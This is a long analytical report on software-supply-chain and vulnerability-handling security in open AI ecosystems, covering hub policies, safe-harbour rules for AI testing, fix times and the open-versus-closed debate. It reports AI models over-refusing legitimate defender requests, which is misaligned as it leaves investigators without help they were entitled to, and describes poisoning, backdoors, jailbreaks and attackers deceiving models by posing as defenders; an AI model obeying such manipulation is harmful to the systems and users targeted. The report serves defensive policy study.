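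Many open language-model projects rely on the same software without any formal standard. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (Liu, Hu et al., 2025) examined 52 such projects, which used 482 packages between them. About 60% of the packages appeared in only one project, but PyTorch appeared in more than 40. A serious flaw in PyTorch would therefore affect most of these projects, yet only 30 of the 52 had a file listing their dependencies.

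Sharing one loading program does not necessarily expose more users on average. Suppose users divide evenly among ten programs, each with a 5% chance of a serious flaw in a given year. On average, 5% of users are exposed each year, and at least one program fails in about 40% of years. If everyone uses a single program with the same chance of a flaw, the average is unchanged, but all users are exposed at once in about one year in twenty. A popular program attracts more attackers, which raises the chance that someone finds and uses a flaw, but it also attracts more reviewers, and one repair can protect all users, as when PyTorch changed its default.

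The objection therefore applies more to shared programs than to shared records. A list of hashes contains no code to run, and different programs can read it, so a bug in one need not affect the others. A signing service that everyone trusted would be a more attractive target, because an attacker who controlled it might obtain certificates in other people's names. The OpenSSF format reduces dependence on any one signing service by letting publishers use their own keys, a company's internal certificates or Sigstore.

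## Acceptable-use rules and permission to test

Signatures and component lists help users avoid a tampered model. Acceptable-use rules apply to people who upload models, run them or test them for flaws. The fourth claim about open development is that unclear rules make misuse easier and slow honest testing.

Separate sets of rules cover acceptable use and permission to test. A hub's upload rules govern what people may publish there. A model's licence, or the terms of service for a hosted model, governs what users may do with it. A vendor's testing rules specify which flaws outsiders may look for and whether the vendor promises not to sue them.

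### What a hub may remove

Hugging Face bans content that "attempts to transmit or generate malicious code", according to the copy of its policy that ConductAtlas' *Platform Abuse and Security Violations* recorded in May 2026. That ban clearly covers a pickle file that steals passwords. A backdoor that makes an agent run an attacker's commands probably falls under the same policy's ban on content designed to gain unauthorised access to systems. But a dataset that trains a model to favour one company over another contains no malicious code and gives no one unauthorised access.

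Vague wording in its policy may help Hugging Face. The hub can also act against content outside its listed categories, and ConductAtlas notes that the policy gives no criteria or process for such decisions. Hugging Face could therefore remove a poisoned dataset without first proving that it fits a definition. But a researcher who publishes a backdoored model for testing detectors can't be sure it will stay online.

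GitHub more explicitly permits research. It forbids using the platform to deliver malicious programs but allows "content that is used for research into vulnerabilities, malware, or exploits". GitHub regards npm, the JavaScript registry, as a place for installing code rather than researching it. A model hub is harder to classify because one person may study a repository that another installs.

GitHub's malware rule doesn't clearly forbid uploading poisoned data such as Poison Fountain's deliberately faulty code. The rule defines technical harm as overuse of resources, physical damage, downtime, denial of service or data loss, and the faulty code doesn't directly cause any of these. Other GitHub rules may cover it.

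Even a clear rule works only if someone notices the violation and the platform acts. Hugging Face's ban on malware did not keep out the fake privacy-filter repository. Users can report a repository as an ethical issue, a legal issue, "not working" or "other". According to Hugging Face's *Moderation*, the report then opens a public discussion. This warns other users but also alerts the uploader. Users can also email security concerns to Hugging Face.

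Hugging Face has not always removed other kinds of banned content. When journalists sent it links to models for making sexual deepfakes, the company removed some but not all of them, according to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*.

### Licences and anonymous attackers

Licence terms have little effect on poisoning. Someone who plants text in a comment section never downloads the model or agrees to its licence. Someone who adds a backdoor to downloaded weights may have agreed to the terms, but can publish the result from a new account under a false name. The developer would have to identify that person before enforcing the licence.

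Terms of use can still discourage honest people from investigating a model, though an attacker who wants to copy it has little reason to obey them. Mistral AI's terms, in an extract published by ConductAtlas, forbid customers to "reverse engineer, decompile, or otherwise attempt to discover" a product's underlying components, including its weights. A customer who suspects a backdoor could break this rule by trying to work out how the model operates.

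### How vendors receive reports of AI flaws

Testing rules have the most plausible connection to security, since a researcher who fears a lawsuit or a closed account may not look for a flaw or may keep quiet about it. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (Piao, Woods and Li, 2025) examined the rules of 264 AI vendors, drawn from product lists in nine AI categories by Gartner, a market research firm. The sample includes OpenAI, Google, Apple, DeepSeek and many smaller companies that sell AI applications or tools for building them.

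To find out whether each company had a channel for reporting security flaws, the researchers checked its website, search engines, and bug bounty platforms, where companies invite outsiders to report flaws, often for payment. They found one at 168 companies (64%), although 21 of these offered little more than a contact address. About 40% of all the companies paid for valid reports. Only 48 (18%) explicitly mentioned AI vulnerabilities.

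Piao and colleagues sorted the companies into three profiles:

| Profile | Companies | Treatment of AI flaws | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proactive | 46 | Rules address AI flaws or direct reports to a separate channel | Google, Microsoft, Anthropic, OpenAI, Hugging Face |
| Silent | 115 | Company accepts security reports, but its own rules do not mention AI | Cursor, Intel, Samsung, Zoom |
| Restrictive | 103 | No reporting channel (96 companies) or an explicit refusal of AI reports (7) | Tripadvisor, Nubank |

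The name "restrictive" is a little misleading, because most of these companies had published no way to report a flaw. A company with no stated policy on AI flaws may still accept a report of one. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, fixed a flaw that let attackers run code through planted instructions, even though its policy did not mention AI.

Data poisoning appeared only seven times in the companies' lists of AI flaws, six of them as a flaw they accepted reports of. Jailbreaks appeared eleven times, and only three companies accepted reports of them. Google explained that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. Poisoning can harm other customers, which may be why the few companies that mention it usually accept reports.

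Unclear rules are also common among vendors of closed products. The study does not compare open and closed vendors, but it samples companies with commercial products and excludes volunteer projects with no company behind them. The researchers classed only nine companies, including Hugging Face, as active supporters of AI testing. Among vendors of data science and machine learning platforms, 68% had no reporting channel. These platforms may be harder for outsiders to reach than a public chatbot, but customers use them to prepare data and train models, so poisoning is an obvious concern.

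Closed products can also apply rules that users cannot see. In June 2026, Anthropic apologised for silently limiting Claude Fable 5's answers to people suspected of trying to copy its technology, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *The U.S. Is Losing the AI Credibility War—to Itself*. An outside tester who triggered this limit could have mistaken the restricted answers for the model's normal behaviour.

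### Promises not to sue

In 2024, researchers compared the policies of seven leading developers of generative AI and found that none fully protected outside researchers. Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief on that work, says companies often blocked safety research through their terms of service or suspended people who reported flaws. It proposes a safe harbour, a company's commitment to protect people who test its systems in good faith. Companies already give selected researchers access, but a talk on the proposal, *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation & Red Teaming*, argued that this leaves other researchers afraid of losing their accounts and makes the research less representative.

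In 2022, the US Justice Department announced that it would no longer bring criminal charges under the main federal hacking law for good-faith security research. The policy concerns security flaws, so it may not cover testing whether a model gives biased or dangerous answers. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, said in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research". It also does not stop a company from suing a researcher or closing their account.

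In January 2026, HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes for other companies, published the *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*. A company that adopts it exempts good-faith testing from any conflicting terms of service and agrees not to take legal action, even if the researcher gets around technical protections. The statement covers unintended outcomes as well as ordinary security flaws, so it could protect someone who finds that poisoned data has changed a model's behaviour. But it applies only to systems that the company owns or controls, so a company that builds a chatbot on another developer's model cannot give permission to test that model.

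HackerOne turns on its older safe harbour for conventional security research by default in new programmes, but leaves companies to opt in to the AI version. pwnkit's *HackerOne Program Audit* (2026) found the older one in only 171 of 590 visible programmes (29%) in May.

The largest developers mostly use their own rules. Anthropic promised in May 2026 to take no legal action against people who, "in our sole determination", make a good-faith effort to follow its policy. It generally presumes good faith if they follow the guidelines. HackerOne advises against letting the company alone decide who acted in good faith. Testers must wait for Anthropic's written confirmation before publishing a flaw. The programme excludes jailbreaks, which researchers can report to a separate address. It also normally pays nothing for reports of dependency hijacking, in which an attacker takes over a package that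 a product relies on.

In rules archived in July 2024, OpenAI promised safe harbour for research that followed its security programme's guidelines. In March 2026, it added a public programme for safety problems that may not count as security flaws (OpenAI, 2026). The new programme pays for reports of problems such as planted text that can hijack a user's agent at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, which OpenAI covers in occasional private programmes, and does not list poisoned training data. OpenAI may consider other flaws if they lead directly to user harm and have a specific remedy, but a backdoor might not qualify, since removing one can require retraining.

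Piao and colleagues' evidence on Google, Microsoft and Meta extends only to August 2025. By then, all three were active supporters. Google had a separate channel for abuse risks, and Microsoft had published a table for judging the severity of AI flaws.

Researchers who study open-weight models depend less on such promises because they can plant a backdoor in their own copy and try to detect it without endangering other users or risking a suspended account. The licence still applies, but the developer does not have to approve each experiment. Permission matters much more when researchers test a closed fine-tuning service for poisoning, because they have to send harmful examples to the vendor.

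### When a hosted model refuses a defender

Rules against misuse can also hinder the investigation of an attack. After the July intrusion, providers' safety filters blocked Hugging Face from using commercial models to analyse its logs because the filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face instead ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on its own servers, which it notes also kept the stolen credentials in the logs from leaving the company.

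The OpenAI models behind the intrusion faced fewer restrictions. OpenAI (2026) later disclosed that it had been testing them with reduced refusals and without the filters that normally block high-risk hacking.

Campbell (2026), in *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders*, measured how often this kind of refusal happens, using 2,390 requests from a competition in which American students defend live computer systems against professional attackers. A model refused 12.2% of the requests overall. It refused 34.3% of those about malware analysis, 18.9% of those about incident response, and none of those about log analysis.

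The wording of the requests may explain why that last result seems to conflict with Hugging Face's experience. The model was 2.72 times as likely to refuse when a request contained words such as "exploit" or "payload", even if the students explained that they were defenders. Ordinary logs contain few such words, while Hugging Face's logs were full of attack commands.

A similar problem arose in October, when attackers stole keys from the open-source coding platform OpenCode. According to 72news.ru's *Нейросети отказались расследовать хакерские атаки из-за систем защиты* (2026), which summarises an Axios report, leading models helped with the investigation at first but refused once the team uploaded code that might be malicious. OpenCode had to get special access from OpenAI to continue.

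Providers have good reason to be cautious, because a criminal can claim to be investigating an attack and the provider may have only the text of the request to go on. CNA's *Chinese AI's role in stopping rogue OpenAI agent* reports that attackers in recent breaches had tricked models into helping by presenting their work as defence. Removing the filters for anyone who claims to be a defender would therefore help attackers too. Hugging Face itself said that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

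Vetting users in advance is a more promising answer. SC Media describes programmes in which OpenAI and Anthropic give approved organisations access to models with stronger hacking abilities. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme after the intrusion. But a small open-source project may not think to apply until an attack has begun, when even a short delay is harmful. Hugging Face recommends having a capable model ready to run locally before an incident. Attackers can download the same open-weight model, but denying it to defenders would not stop attackers from using it.

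### Whether unclear rules cause attacks

None of these studies links unclear rules to more poisoning or other attacks. Piao and colleagues compared the timing and subjects of companies' policies with 320 public AI incidents, but did not test whether companies with vague policies had more incidents. They also left the effect of policy design on reporting and repairs to future research.

The known attacks give little support to the claim either. Hugging Face's rules already prohibited the malware in the fake privacy-filter repository, and the people who used stolen credentials to publish malicious versions of LiteLLM would have known they lacked permission even without a clearer policy. Unclear testing rules could still leave more flaws undiscovered, but any such effect may well be stronger for closed products, because researchers cannot test their own copy.

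## How quickly vulnerabilities are found and fixed

Permission to test affects whether anyone looks for a flaw. Someone then has to find it, a maintainer has to fix it, and users have to install the fix, preferably before an attacker acts. Studies often report a single "time to fix", but they differ in which events they count as the start and end.

| Clock | Starts when | Stops when |
|---|---|---|
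| Introduction to discovery | A developer releases the first version with the flaw | Someone finds the flaw (many studies use the date it became public) |
| Report to fix | The finder tells the maintainer | The maintainer releases a corrected version |
| Fix to installation | The corrected version appears | A given user runs it |
| Disclosure to attack | The details become public | Someone uses the flaw in an attack |

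A user is safe from a published flaw only if they install the fix before an attack reaches them, so even a maintainer who fixes every report within a day can't protect users who update once a year.

### Why a poisoned model rarely has a clock

An ordinary software flaw can get a CVE, a public identifier tied to particular versions of a program. The maintainer fixes the faulty lines and releases a new version, and users can check whether they have it.

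It may be unclear which training documents caused a poisoned model's harmful behaviour, and there is no agreed test for whether further training has removed it. Even if the developer publishes a clean version, copies and derivatives under other names stay unchanged.

Even the danger of pickle files often does not count as a vulnerability. According to the *Participation Guidelines* of huntr, a bug bounty platform that specialises in open-source AI software, a library that loads pickle files on the user's own computer will probably be labelled "informational". The exception is a library with a built-in server through which remote users can upload such files and run code. When huntr switched to AI projects in 2023, it said that definitions in the field were still changing. Its working test was whether an attack could directly let someone read or alter a model or its training data without permission.

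Some flaws in the software around models are hard to classify too. In *Security in the Wild*, Gomez-Rangel, Lee and Liu studied security advisories for inference frameworks, the programs that run models. Of 29 advisories, 15 had no category from CWE, the standard list of software weaknesses. Some of these flaws came from features such as prefix caching, which reuses earlier computation when prompts begin the same way and can leak information through response times. Others were ordinary memory errors that nobody had analysed closely enough to classify.

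The statistics on finding and fixing flaws mostly cover conventional mistakes in AI software. They do not measure how long poisoned datasets or backdoored models stay in use.

### Bug bounty reports on AI projects

Ayala and Garcia (2025) collected 6,427 bounty reports on open-source projects from huntr for *Poster*, a short conference paper. Reports on AI projects took 85.7 days to review on average. Maintainers had fixed 50.5% of the flaws with a severity rating in AI projects, compared with 99.7% of the flaws in other projects. Of the AI project flaws with a CVE, 44.4% were missing from the National Vulnerability Database (NVD), the US catalogue that many warning tools use.

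Ayala and Garcia see the low share of fixes as a sign that AI flaws are harder to patch, but the two groups of reports come from different periods. Reports on non-AI projects date from before October 2023, while reports on AI projects date from the end of September 2023 to February 2025. Protect AI bought huntr in August 2023, and the platform then stopped offering bounties on non-AI projects.

Huntr also changed its rules for publishing reports. *Investigating Vulnerability Disclosures in Open-Source Software Using Bug Bounty Reports* (Ayala, Tung and Garcia, 2025), the earlier study behind the comparison, notes that unreviewed reports generally stayed private. After the sale, huntr prioritized publishing reports when a maintainer was uncooperative or did not answer. It now queues every report for publication 90 days after submission, although maintainers can ask for more time.

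Such a change can produce a large gap even if maintainers behave as before. If they fix 500 of 1,000 valid reports and ignore the rest, a platform that publishes only the reports they have dealt with will show a fix rate near 100%, while one that publishes every report after 90 days will show 50%. Some of the AI reports were also very recent when the researchers collected them, so their maintainers had less time to fix the flaws. AI flaws may still be harder to fix, but the 49-point gap is poor evidence of that.

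The 85.7-day average has a similar problem, because it may reflect huntr's publication schedule more than the maintainers' work. A 90-day publication rule would produce a cluster just below 90 days. Of the AI reports, 81.5% took between one and three months and only 3.3% took less than a month. In the earlier study, at least 64% of the bounty reports with a CVE were closed within a month.

The missing NVD entries have a partly separate cause. NIST, which runs the database, stopped processing many new entries in 2024, when most of the AI reports were arriving. In the earlier data, Ayala and colleagues found only 47 of about 5,000 CVEs missing. Whatever the cause, a tool that relies on the NVD cannot warn users about a flaw the database doesn't list.

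Of the AI flaws, 72% were rated high or critical in severity. The most common type was path traversal, which lets an attacker make a program open files outside the folder it should use. Faulty access control, denial of service and command injection came next. Web developers have dealt with all four types for decades.

### Flaws that stay hidden for years

Liu and colleagues traced 890 known flaws in the packages behind 52 open language-model projects. Half had been in released versions for more than 56.2 months before anyone disclosed them, compared with 39 months in an earlier study of Python packages in general.

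The difference is weaker evidence about AI than it appears, because three packages, TensorFlow, Django and Ansible, account for 71% of the flaws. Django is a framework for building websites and Ansible is a tool for managing servers, so much of the comparison is between a few old, heavily examined projects and Python as a whole. The dates are also uncertain, because the study counts from the first affected version. If an advisory simply lists every version before the fix, the flaw will look as old as the project.

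Better security work can lengthen the measured delay between a flaw's introduction and its disclosure. If researchers search an old program thoroughly and find twenty flaws from ten years ago, the median age of flaws at disclosure rises, even though the program becomes safer.

Developers had fixed 68.9% of the flaws before disclosure. They fixed another 28% afterwards, with a median delay of 25 days, and never fixed the remaining 3.1%, which were mostly in less popular packages. Critical flaws took a median of 15 days.

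The projects that use these packages then had to update. Half of the security-related version updates came within 11 days of a safe release, but the slowest took 502 days. The 11-day median leaves out projects that never updated. Only 9 of the 52 projects had merged any change related to a vulnerability. About three quarters of the projects that listed their dependencies still allowed at least one vulnerable version.

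Gomez-Rangel and colleagues studied 50 advisories for newer software, published up to June 2025. The advisories covered ten applications built on language models and three inference frameworks (llama.cpp, vLLM and Amazon's SageMaker toolkit). The median time to fix was 41 days for the applications and 398.5 days for the frameworks. The averages were higher, at 234 and 504 days, because a few flaws lasted very long.

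These figures measure the time from the release of a vulnerable version to the release of a fixed one, so they include both the time to find the flaw and the time to fix it. If a flaw goes unnoticed for a year and the maintainer fixes it an hour after the report, it counts as 365 days. When an advisory gave no starting version, the researchers assumed that the flaw had existed since the project's first release. They did this for 14 of the 29 framework flaws but only 5 of the 17 application flaws, which may explain part of the difference. The longest case, 2,340 days, must belong to the SageMaker toolkit, since the other two frameworks first appeared in 2023.

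How fast AI software appears to be patched also depends on the comparison. The study cites an average patch delay of about 40 days for traditional open-source projects, which makes AI software look slow. It also cites averages of about two years for Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, and seven years for the encryption library OpenSSL, which make AI software look fast. The comparison with these older projects is uneven, because a project that started in 2023 cannot yet contain a seven-year-old flaw.

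Four of the 50 flaws had no fix, and all four were rated high or critical. Fixing one would have required developers to restructure how the application builds its database queries. Maintainers decided not to patch another because it affected only an unusual setup or a retired version of the software.

### Twice as many disclosures in 2026

AI systems now find many software flaws themselves, which could change all these times. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of evidence up to November 2026, compares these systems' capabilities against ten years of public records. By October 2025, AI agents had found, confirmed and patched flaws in real software without human help.

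From January to October 2026, vendors and other organisations published 89,749 CVE records, compared with 39,638 in the same months of 2025. The monthly count almost quadrupled during 2026, reaching 16,949 in October. The share rated high or critical rose from 46% in 2025 to 56% in the latest four months. Among flaws whose code researchers could date, severe ones that were at least ten years old were reported 6 to 11 times as often as in 2025.

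It is unclear how much of this is due to AI. Only 2.4% to 2.8% of the 2026 records in each quarter list an AI system as the finder, but most records don't list any tool. Vendors and projects published 2.8 times as many records about their own software as a year earlier, while outside organisations published 1.6 times as many. The owners of the code may therefore have gained the most from AI so far.

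Repair times hardly changed from 2016 to 2026. Lbath and colleagues sampled 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that reports flaws to vendors and gives them 120 days to respond. The median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year. The median for the most recent quarter was 148 days, but it is based on only 28 fixed cases over six weeks.

Ten years of steady medians are weaker evidence of stability than they seem. The typical time falls just short of the programme's deadline, as with huntr. Vendors who work towards a 120-day limit may keep meeting it even as their workload grows, until they can no longer cope. The median also leaves out flaws that vendors never fixed, and none of the sampled advisories credits an AI system.

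Chrome's public bug tracker shows that its developers fixed bugs reported by outsiders in a median of 50 days from 2020 to 2023 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. For reports that named an AI system as the finder, the median was 16 to 26 days. Google has far more staff than a volunteer project, so these times show what a well-funded team can do with such reports.

### Attacks within hours

The time from disclosure to attack did not clearly shorten from 2022 to 2026. The US cybersecurity agency CISA keeps a catalogue of flaws that attackers have used. For flaws it listed within 90 days of the CVE record, Lbath and colleagues found a median delay of 2 to 5 days each year. Between 24% and 30% of these flaws were in the catalogue by the day the record appeared, also with no trend.

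Attackers exploited some AI tools much faster. In a newsletter covering a week in April 2026, Security Unlocked reported that attackers exploited Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, 20 hours after its developers published an advisory. They exploited LMDeploy, which runs language models on servers, after 13 hours, and the programming notebook Marimo after 10. The newsletter's fourth example, Flowise, is less convincing because its CVE number dates from 2025, so attackers may have had much longer than a day.

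The median could have stayed the same despite these attacks. The newsletter picked fast cases, and a handful of them would hardly move a median based on all the flaws in the catalogue. The catalogue also records when CISA listed a flaw, which may be days after the first attack, so a flaw that attackers used within 10 hours could appear there as a three-day case. Two to five days was already very fast before AI systems could write working attacks.

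According to figures from the security company Mandiant, cited by Lbath and colleagues, attacks on a vulnerability in 2018 and 2019 began an average of 63 days after its patch. By 2023 the gap had shrunk to 5 days, although AI systems were not yet finding flaws in real software. By 2025, attacks began an estimated average of 7 days before the patch.

AI could further shorten the time attackers need to exploit a vulnerability. Attackers can see from a fix which lines of code were wrong, and in tests Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview turned public browser fixes into working attacks within hours. The open-weight GLM 5.3 developed attacks on six Firefox releases using only information that was public when each release came out. No source yet attributes a measurable share of real intrusions to such systems.

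Langflow's fix was ready when the advisory appeared, so protection depended on how quickly users installed it. They had 20 hours, but the language-model projects that updated at all usually took days. Other organisations are slow too, having fully dealt with only 26% of known exploited flaws in 2025, according to a Verizon report cited in the review. A three-day dependency cooldown would have left Langflow users exposed unless it made an exception for security fixes.

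Keeping a flaw secret until it is fixed has also become less reliable. Coordinated disclosure gives a maintainer time to fix a flaw privately, on the assumption that nobody else will find it soon. An older estimate put the chance that someone else would find the same flaw at about 5.7% a year. In October 2026, it emerged that three parties had reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks, and that attackers had tried to exploit it before the agreed publication date. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any flaw they find with a language model as already public.

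### More reports than maintainers can handle

Whether maintainers fix a flaw at all seems to depend heavily on how the report reaches them. Lbath and colleagues compared several programmes:

| Programme | How reports reach the maintainers | Reported | Fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz, 2021 | Automatic tests that projects have joined | 23,907 | 71% within 90 days |
| Google's Project Zero, 2019–2021 | Selected reports from human researchers | 376 | 93% |
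| Google's Big Sleep, to October 2026 | Selected reports from an AI system | 87 | 94% |
| syzbot, 2019–2023 | Bulk automatic reports on the Linux kernel | 8,387 | 26% within 90 days |
| Patch the Planet, to November 2026 | Bulk reports | 2,118 | 24% |
| Anthropic, to November 2026 | Bulk reports that a security firm had reviewed | 1,871 | 25% |
| Anthropic, to November 2026 | Bulk reports sent directly | 3,216 | 5% |
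| XBOW, to June 2025 | Bulk reports through HackerOne | 1,060 | 12% |

Patch the Planet and Anthropic had together sent 7,205 reports by November 2026, and about 6,070 were still unfixed. Some were recent, so the share that are fixed should rise. The programmes also differ in the severity of the flaws and in how many reports were correct, so the table doesn't prove that sending fewer reports would get more of them fixed. The problem is also older than AI, since maintainers left most of syzbot's reports unfixed for at least 90 days.

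Repair times can look stable while a backlog grows. Suppose a maintainer can handle ten reports a month and receives eight, so there is no backlog. If the number received doubles to sixteen, six are left over each month, which adds up to 72 after a year. If the maintainer always takes the most urgent new reports first, they will still fix those as quickly as before. The median time to fix counts only fixed reports, so it does not change, and the backlog shows up only in the share of reports fixed.

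Maintainers also have to spend time on incorrect reports. curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended its bug bounty in January 2026 after the share of reports that turned out to be vulnerabilities fell below 5%. Google and HackerOne also suspended some of their reporting channels, according to *Copilot or Culprit?* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026). The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, announced in *huntr.com discontinued* that it would no longer accept reports through huntr. It complained that "the volume exploded and the quality imploded", and said that huntr had not replied when told about the decision.

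The quality of reports then improved, at least at curl. By April 2026, about 16% of its reports were real vulnerabilities, and by October its maintainer described the problem as "high volume, high quality". Many valid reports can be harder to manage than many false ones, because a maintainer has to fix the flaw instead of just closing the report.

*Copilot or Culprit?* covers 120,918 public reports of bugs of all kinds in 101 open-source projects. People had visibly used AI for 0.7% of the reports in 2024 and 8.3% in the third quarter of 2026. They mostly used it to describe or diagnose problems they had run into themselves, but the number of bugs that AI had found rose from 23 in 2025 to 372 in the first nine months of 2026.

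AI made the reports more complete but not more reliable. Half of the reports that involved AI contained nearly all the information a maintainer needs, compared with a third of the others. But after the researchers accounted for the project and date, maintainers confirmed both kinds about equally often. When a report included AI-generated steps or code for reproducing the bug, maintainers rejected that material in 23.5% of cases, compared with 5.1% for other reports.

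The odds that maintainers would confirm a report were 2.25 times as high if AI had helped to reproduce the bug. Using AI only to help with the writing had no clear effect. Among reports that maintainers had decided on, the confirmed share rose by about five percentage points a quarter. But they had reached no clear verdict on 62% of the bugs that AI had found, and those reports received less attention than comparable ones.

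Some organisations now demand more evidence from people who report vulnerabilities. GitHub's *Raising the bar* asks newcomers to its bounty programme to put effort into a working demonstration of the flaw. This moves some of the work from the maintainer to the finder. It may help less as AI gets better at writing such demonstrations, because the maintainer still has to repair the flaw, test the change and release it. Lbath and colleagues recommend that finders include a proposed fix with every confirmed report, and that bounty programmes pay more for reviews and patches than for further discoveries. Maintainers have also begun to use AI, and the share of their replies that involved it rose from 0.07% in 2024 to 3.4% in 2026.

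Owners who scan their own code avoid some of the delay, because the team that finds a flaw can also fix it. Three vendors that did this released many times more fixes than before. A small open-source project can run the same tools, but it may have only one volunteer to deal with the results.

### Reporting duties and private records

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, requires manufacturers from September 11, 2026 to report flaws in their products that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the attack, a fuller notice within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of a fix or workaround becoming available. The reports go to a national response team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

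Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, people who publish open-source software outside any commercial activity do not have the duties of a manufacturer, and organisations that support commercially used open-source projects have fewer duties than manufacturers. A company that builds an open-source AI library into a product it sells must report exploited flaws in that product. The Act may not cover a chatbot that people use only as an online service, because it applies to products and the remote processing they need to work. The EU's AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models, open or closed, to report serious incidents.

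Regulators should learn more about attacks through these duties, but the duties don't create a public record that anyone could use to calculate repair times. They also apply only after an attack or a serious incident, so they don't cover flaws that a company finds and fixes quietly.

Bug bounty programmes can be private, and HackerOne's *Vulnerability Disclosure Standards* place private programmes under strict non-disclosure by default. A company can therefore fix hundreds of reported vulnerabilities without outsiders learning how many there were or how long the fixes took.

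Closed AI developers publish more about flaws in other people's software than about flaws in their own models. Anthropic has a public dashboard of the flaws it reports to outside maintainers, and its *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure* sets a seven-day target for flaws that attackers are already exploiting. OpenAI has reported that 0.53% of the fixes from its Defense Factory, a repair service for partners, had to be undone. These figures don't show how long either company takes to fix a weakness in its own training pipeline, what share of reports about its own systems it leaves unfixed, or how long poisoned data stayed in a training set before anyone noticed.

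Lbath and colleagues calculated Chrome's repair times from a public bug tracker, which shows that a large company can publish enough for outsiders to measure how quickly it fixes vulnerabilities. With a closed model, a fix reaches customers almost immediately, but they can't see when the faulty version went into service or when the company replaced it, so they can't measure how long they were exposed.

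## Whether open development is less secure than closed development

The dispute over whether open development is less secure than closed development is much older than machine learning. Both sides accept that people find flaws more easily when they can see how a system works, but they disagree about whether this helps attackers or defenders more. Repair records cannot settle the dispute because closed developers rarely publish them.

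### The case for closing and the case for staying open

Cal.com, a company that makes scheduling software, closed its code in April 2026 after five years as an open-source project. In *Cal.com is going closed source. Here's why*, Pumfleet blames AI, arguing that exploiting an application used to take a skilled person a lot of time, but now anyone can have an AI system search public code for weaknesses. Pumfleet compares publishing the code to giving attackers "the blueprints to the vault". FOSS Force (2026) replied that closing the code was security through obscurity, which had worked badly in the past and would not work against AI either.

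R Street Institute's policy study *Mapping the Open-Source AI Debate* argues that open-source AI is more susceptible to data poisoning and adversarial attacks because it lacks controlled access, central oversight, standardisation and clear rules on acceptable use. According to the study, these gaps hinder the people who look for vulnerabilities and respond to incidents. This argument about weak defence differs from the argument that open projects give attackers more ways in. The study cites an article in the magazine *CIO* as evidence.

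R Street's main example of an attack is ShadowRay, a campaign against users of Ray, an open-source framework for running machine-learning programs on many computers. A flaw in Ray let attackers steal credentials, control servers remotely and corrupt AI models. The flaw exposed thousands of companies in March 2024, including Uber, Amazon and OpenAI.

Supporters of open development argue that it allows outside scrutiny and avoids dependence on any one vendor. Hugging Face's *AI and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) divides defence into finding a flaw, verifying it, coordinating the response and spreading the fix. Many groups can help with each step in an open ecosystem, whereas a closed one relies on a single vendor for all four, and nobody else can step in if that vendor fails. Hugging Face has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but its own breach three months later lent the argument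 some support, because the company was able to switch to an open-weight model when commercial models refused to analyse the attack.

*Increased security through open source* (2008) adds that secrecy often doesn't last. Source code for some of Diebold's voting machines leaked onto the internet, and researchers who read it found serious programming errors. A closed system may therefore seem well protected at first but end up almost as exposed as an open one, and its users still depend on the producer for every patch.

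Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that open models are safer than closed ones. Nobel and colleagues accept part of this, because anyone can test an open model and publish the results. But being able to inspect a model does little for security if nobody does it. Schneier (2020), in *Open Source Does Not Equal Secure*, contrasts the security code in Linux, which many good engineers have examined, with open-source security libraries that nobody has evaluated. GitHub found that flaws in its libraries went undetected for four years on average.

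### Anderson's symmetry argument

In *Security in Open versus Closed Systems* (2002), the Cambridge security engineer Ross Anderson argued that under certain conditions openness helps attackers and defenders equally. He drew on the theory of how software becomes more reliable as people test it.

Suppose a program has many flaws, and a random test hits flaw i with a small probability Eᵢ. The flaw survives t tests with probability e^(−Eᵢt), and developers remove each flaw as soon as a test hits it. The probability that the next test finds a flaw is then:

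E(t) = Σ Eᵢ e^(−Eᵢt) ≈ K/t

After t tests, the chance that the next test finds a flaw is roughly K/t, where K is higher if the original code was worse. Ten times as much testing therefore makes the next test about a tenth as likely to find a flaw. Testing removes the easy flaws early, so most of the remaining risk comes from flaws that take roughly t tests or more to find. The approximation holds when the flaws vary widely in difficulty, with about as many that take 1,000 to 10,000 tests to find as take 10,000 to 100,000.

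Now suppose the developer hides the code, which makes everyone's tests λ times less productive. The t tests so far count as only t/λ, so more flaws remain. But the attacker's next test is also λ times less productive:

(1/λ) × K/(t/λ) = K/t

With K = 1, after t = 1,000 tests of an open system, an attacker's next test finds a flaw with probability 1/1,000. If the system is closed and λ = 10, the same 1,000 tests remove only as many flaws as 100 tests with the code would. An attacker's next test would then find a flaw with probability 1/100 with full access, but without it the probability is a tenth of that, or 1/1,000 again. Closing the system leaves more flaws but makes them harder for the attacker to find, and the two effects cancel.

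Anderson's *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent*, a later version of the argument, explicitly assumes that there are enough flaws for statistics to work, that the flaws are independent, that testers find them at random, and that developers fix them immediately. Anderson did not claim that real systems meet these conditions. The theorem is useful because any real difference between open and closed systems must come from a condition that fails.

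### Where machine learning breaks the symmetry

A closed company can test its own product with full access, while outsiders test without it. If staff run *a* tests and outsiders run *b*, the testing is equivalent to *a* + *b*/λ tests with full access, and the attacker's next test succeeds with probability *K*/(λ*a* + *b*). For an open system with the same tests, the probability is *K*/(*a* + *b*). With *K* = 1, λ = 10, 100 in-house tests and 900 outside ones, the probability is 1/1,900 for the closed system and 1/1,000 for the open one. The open project would need 1,800 outside tests, twice as many, to match the closed system.

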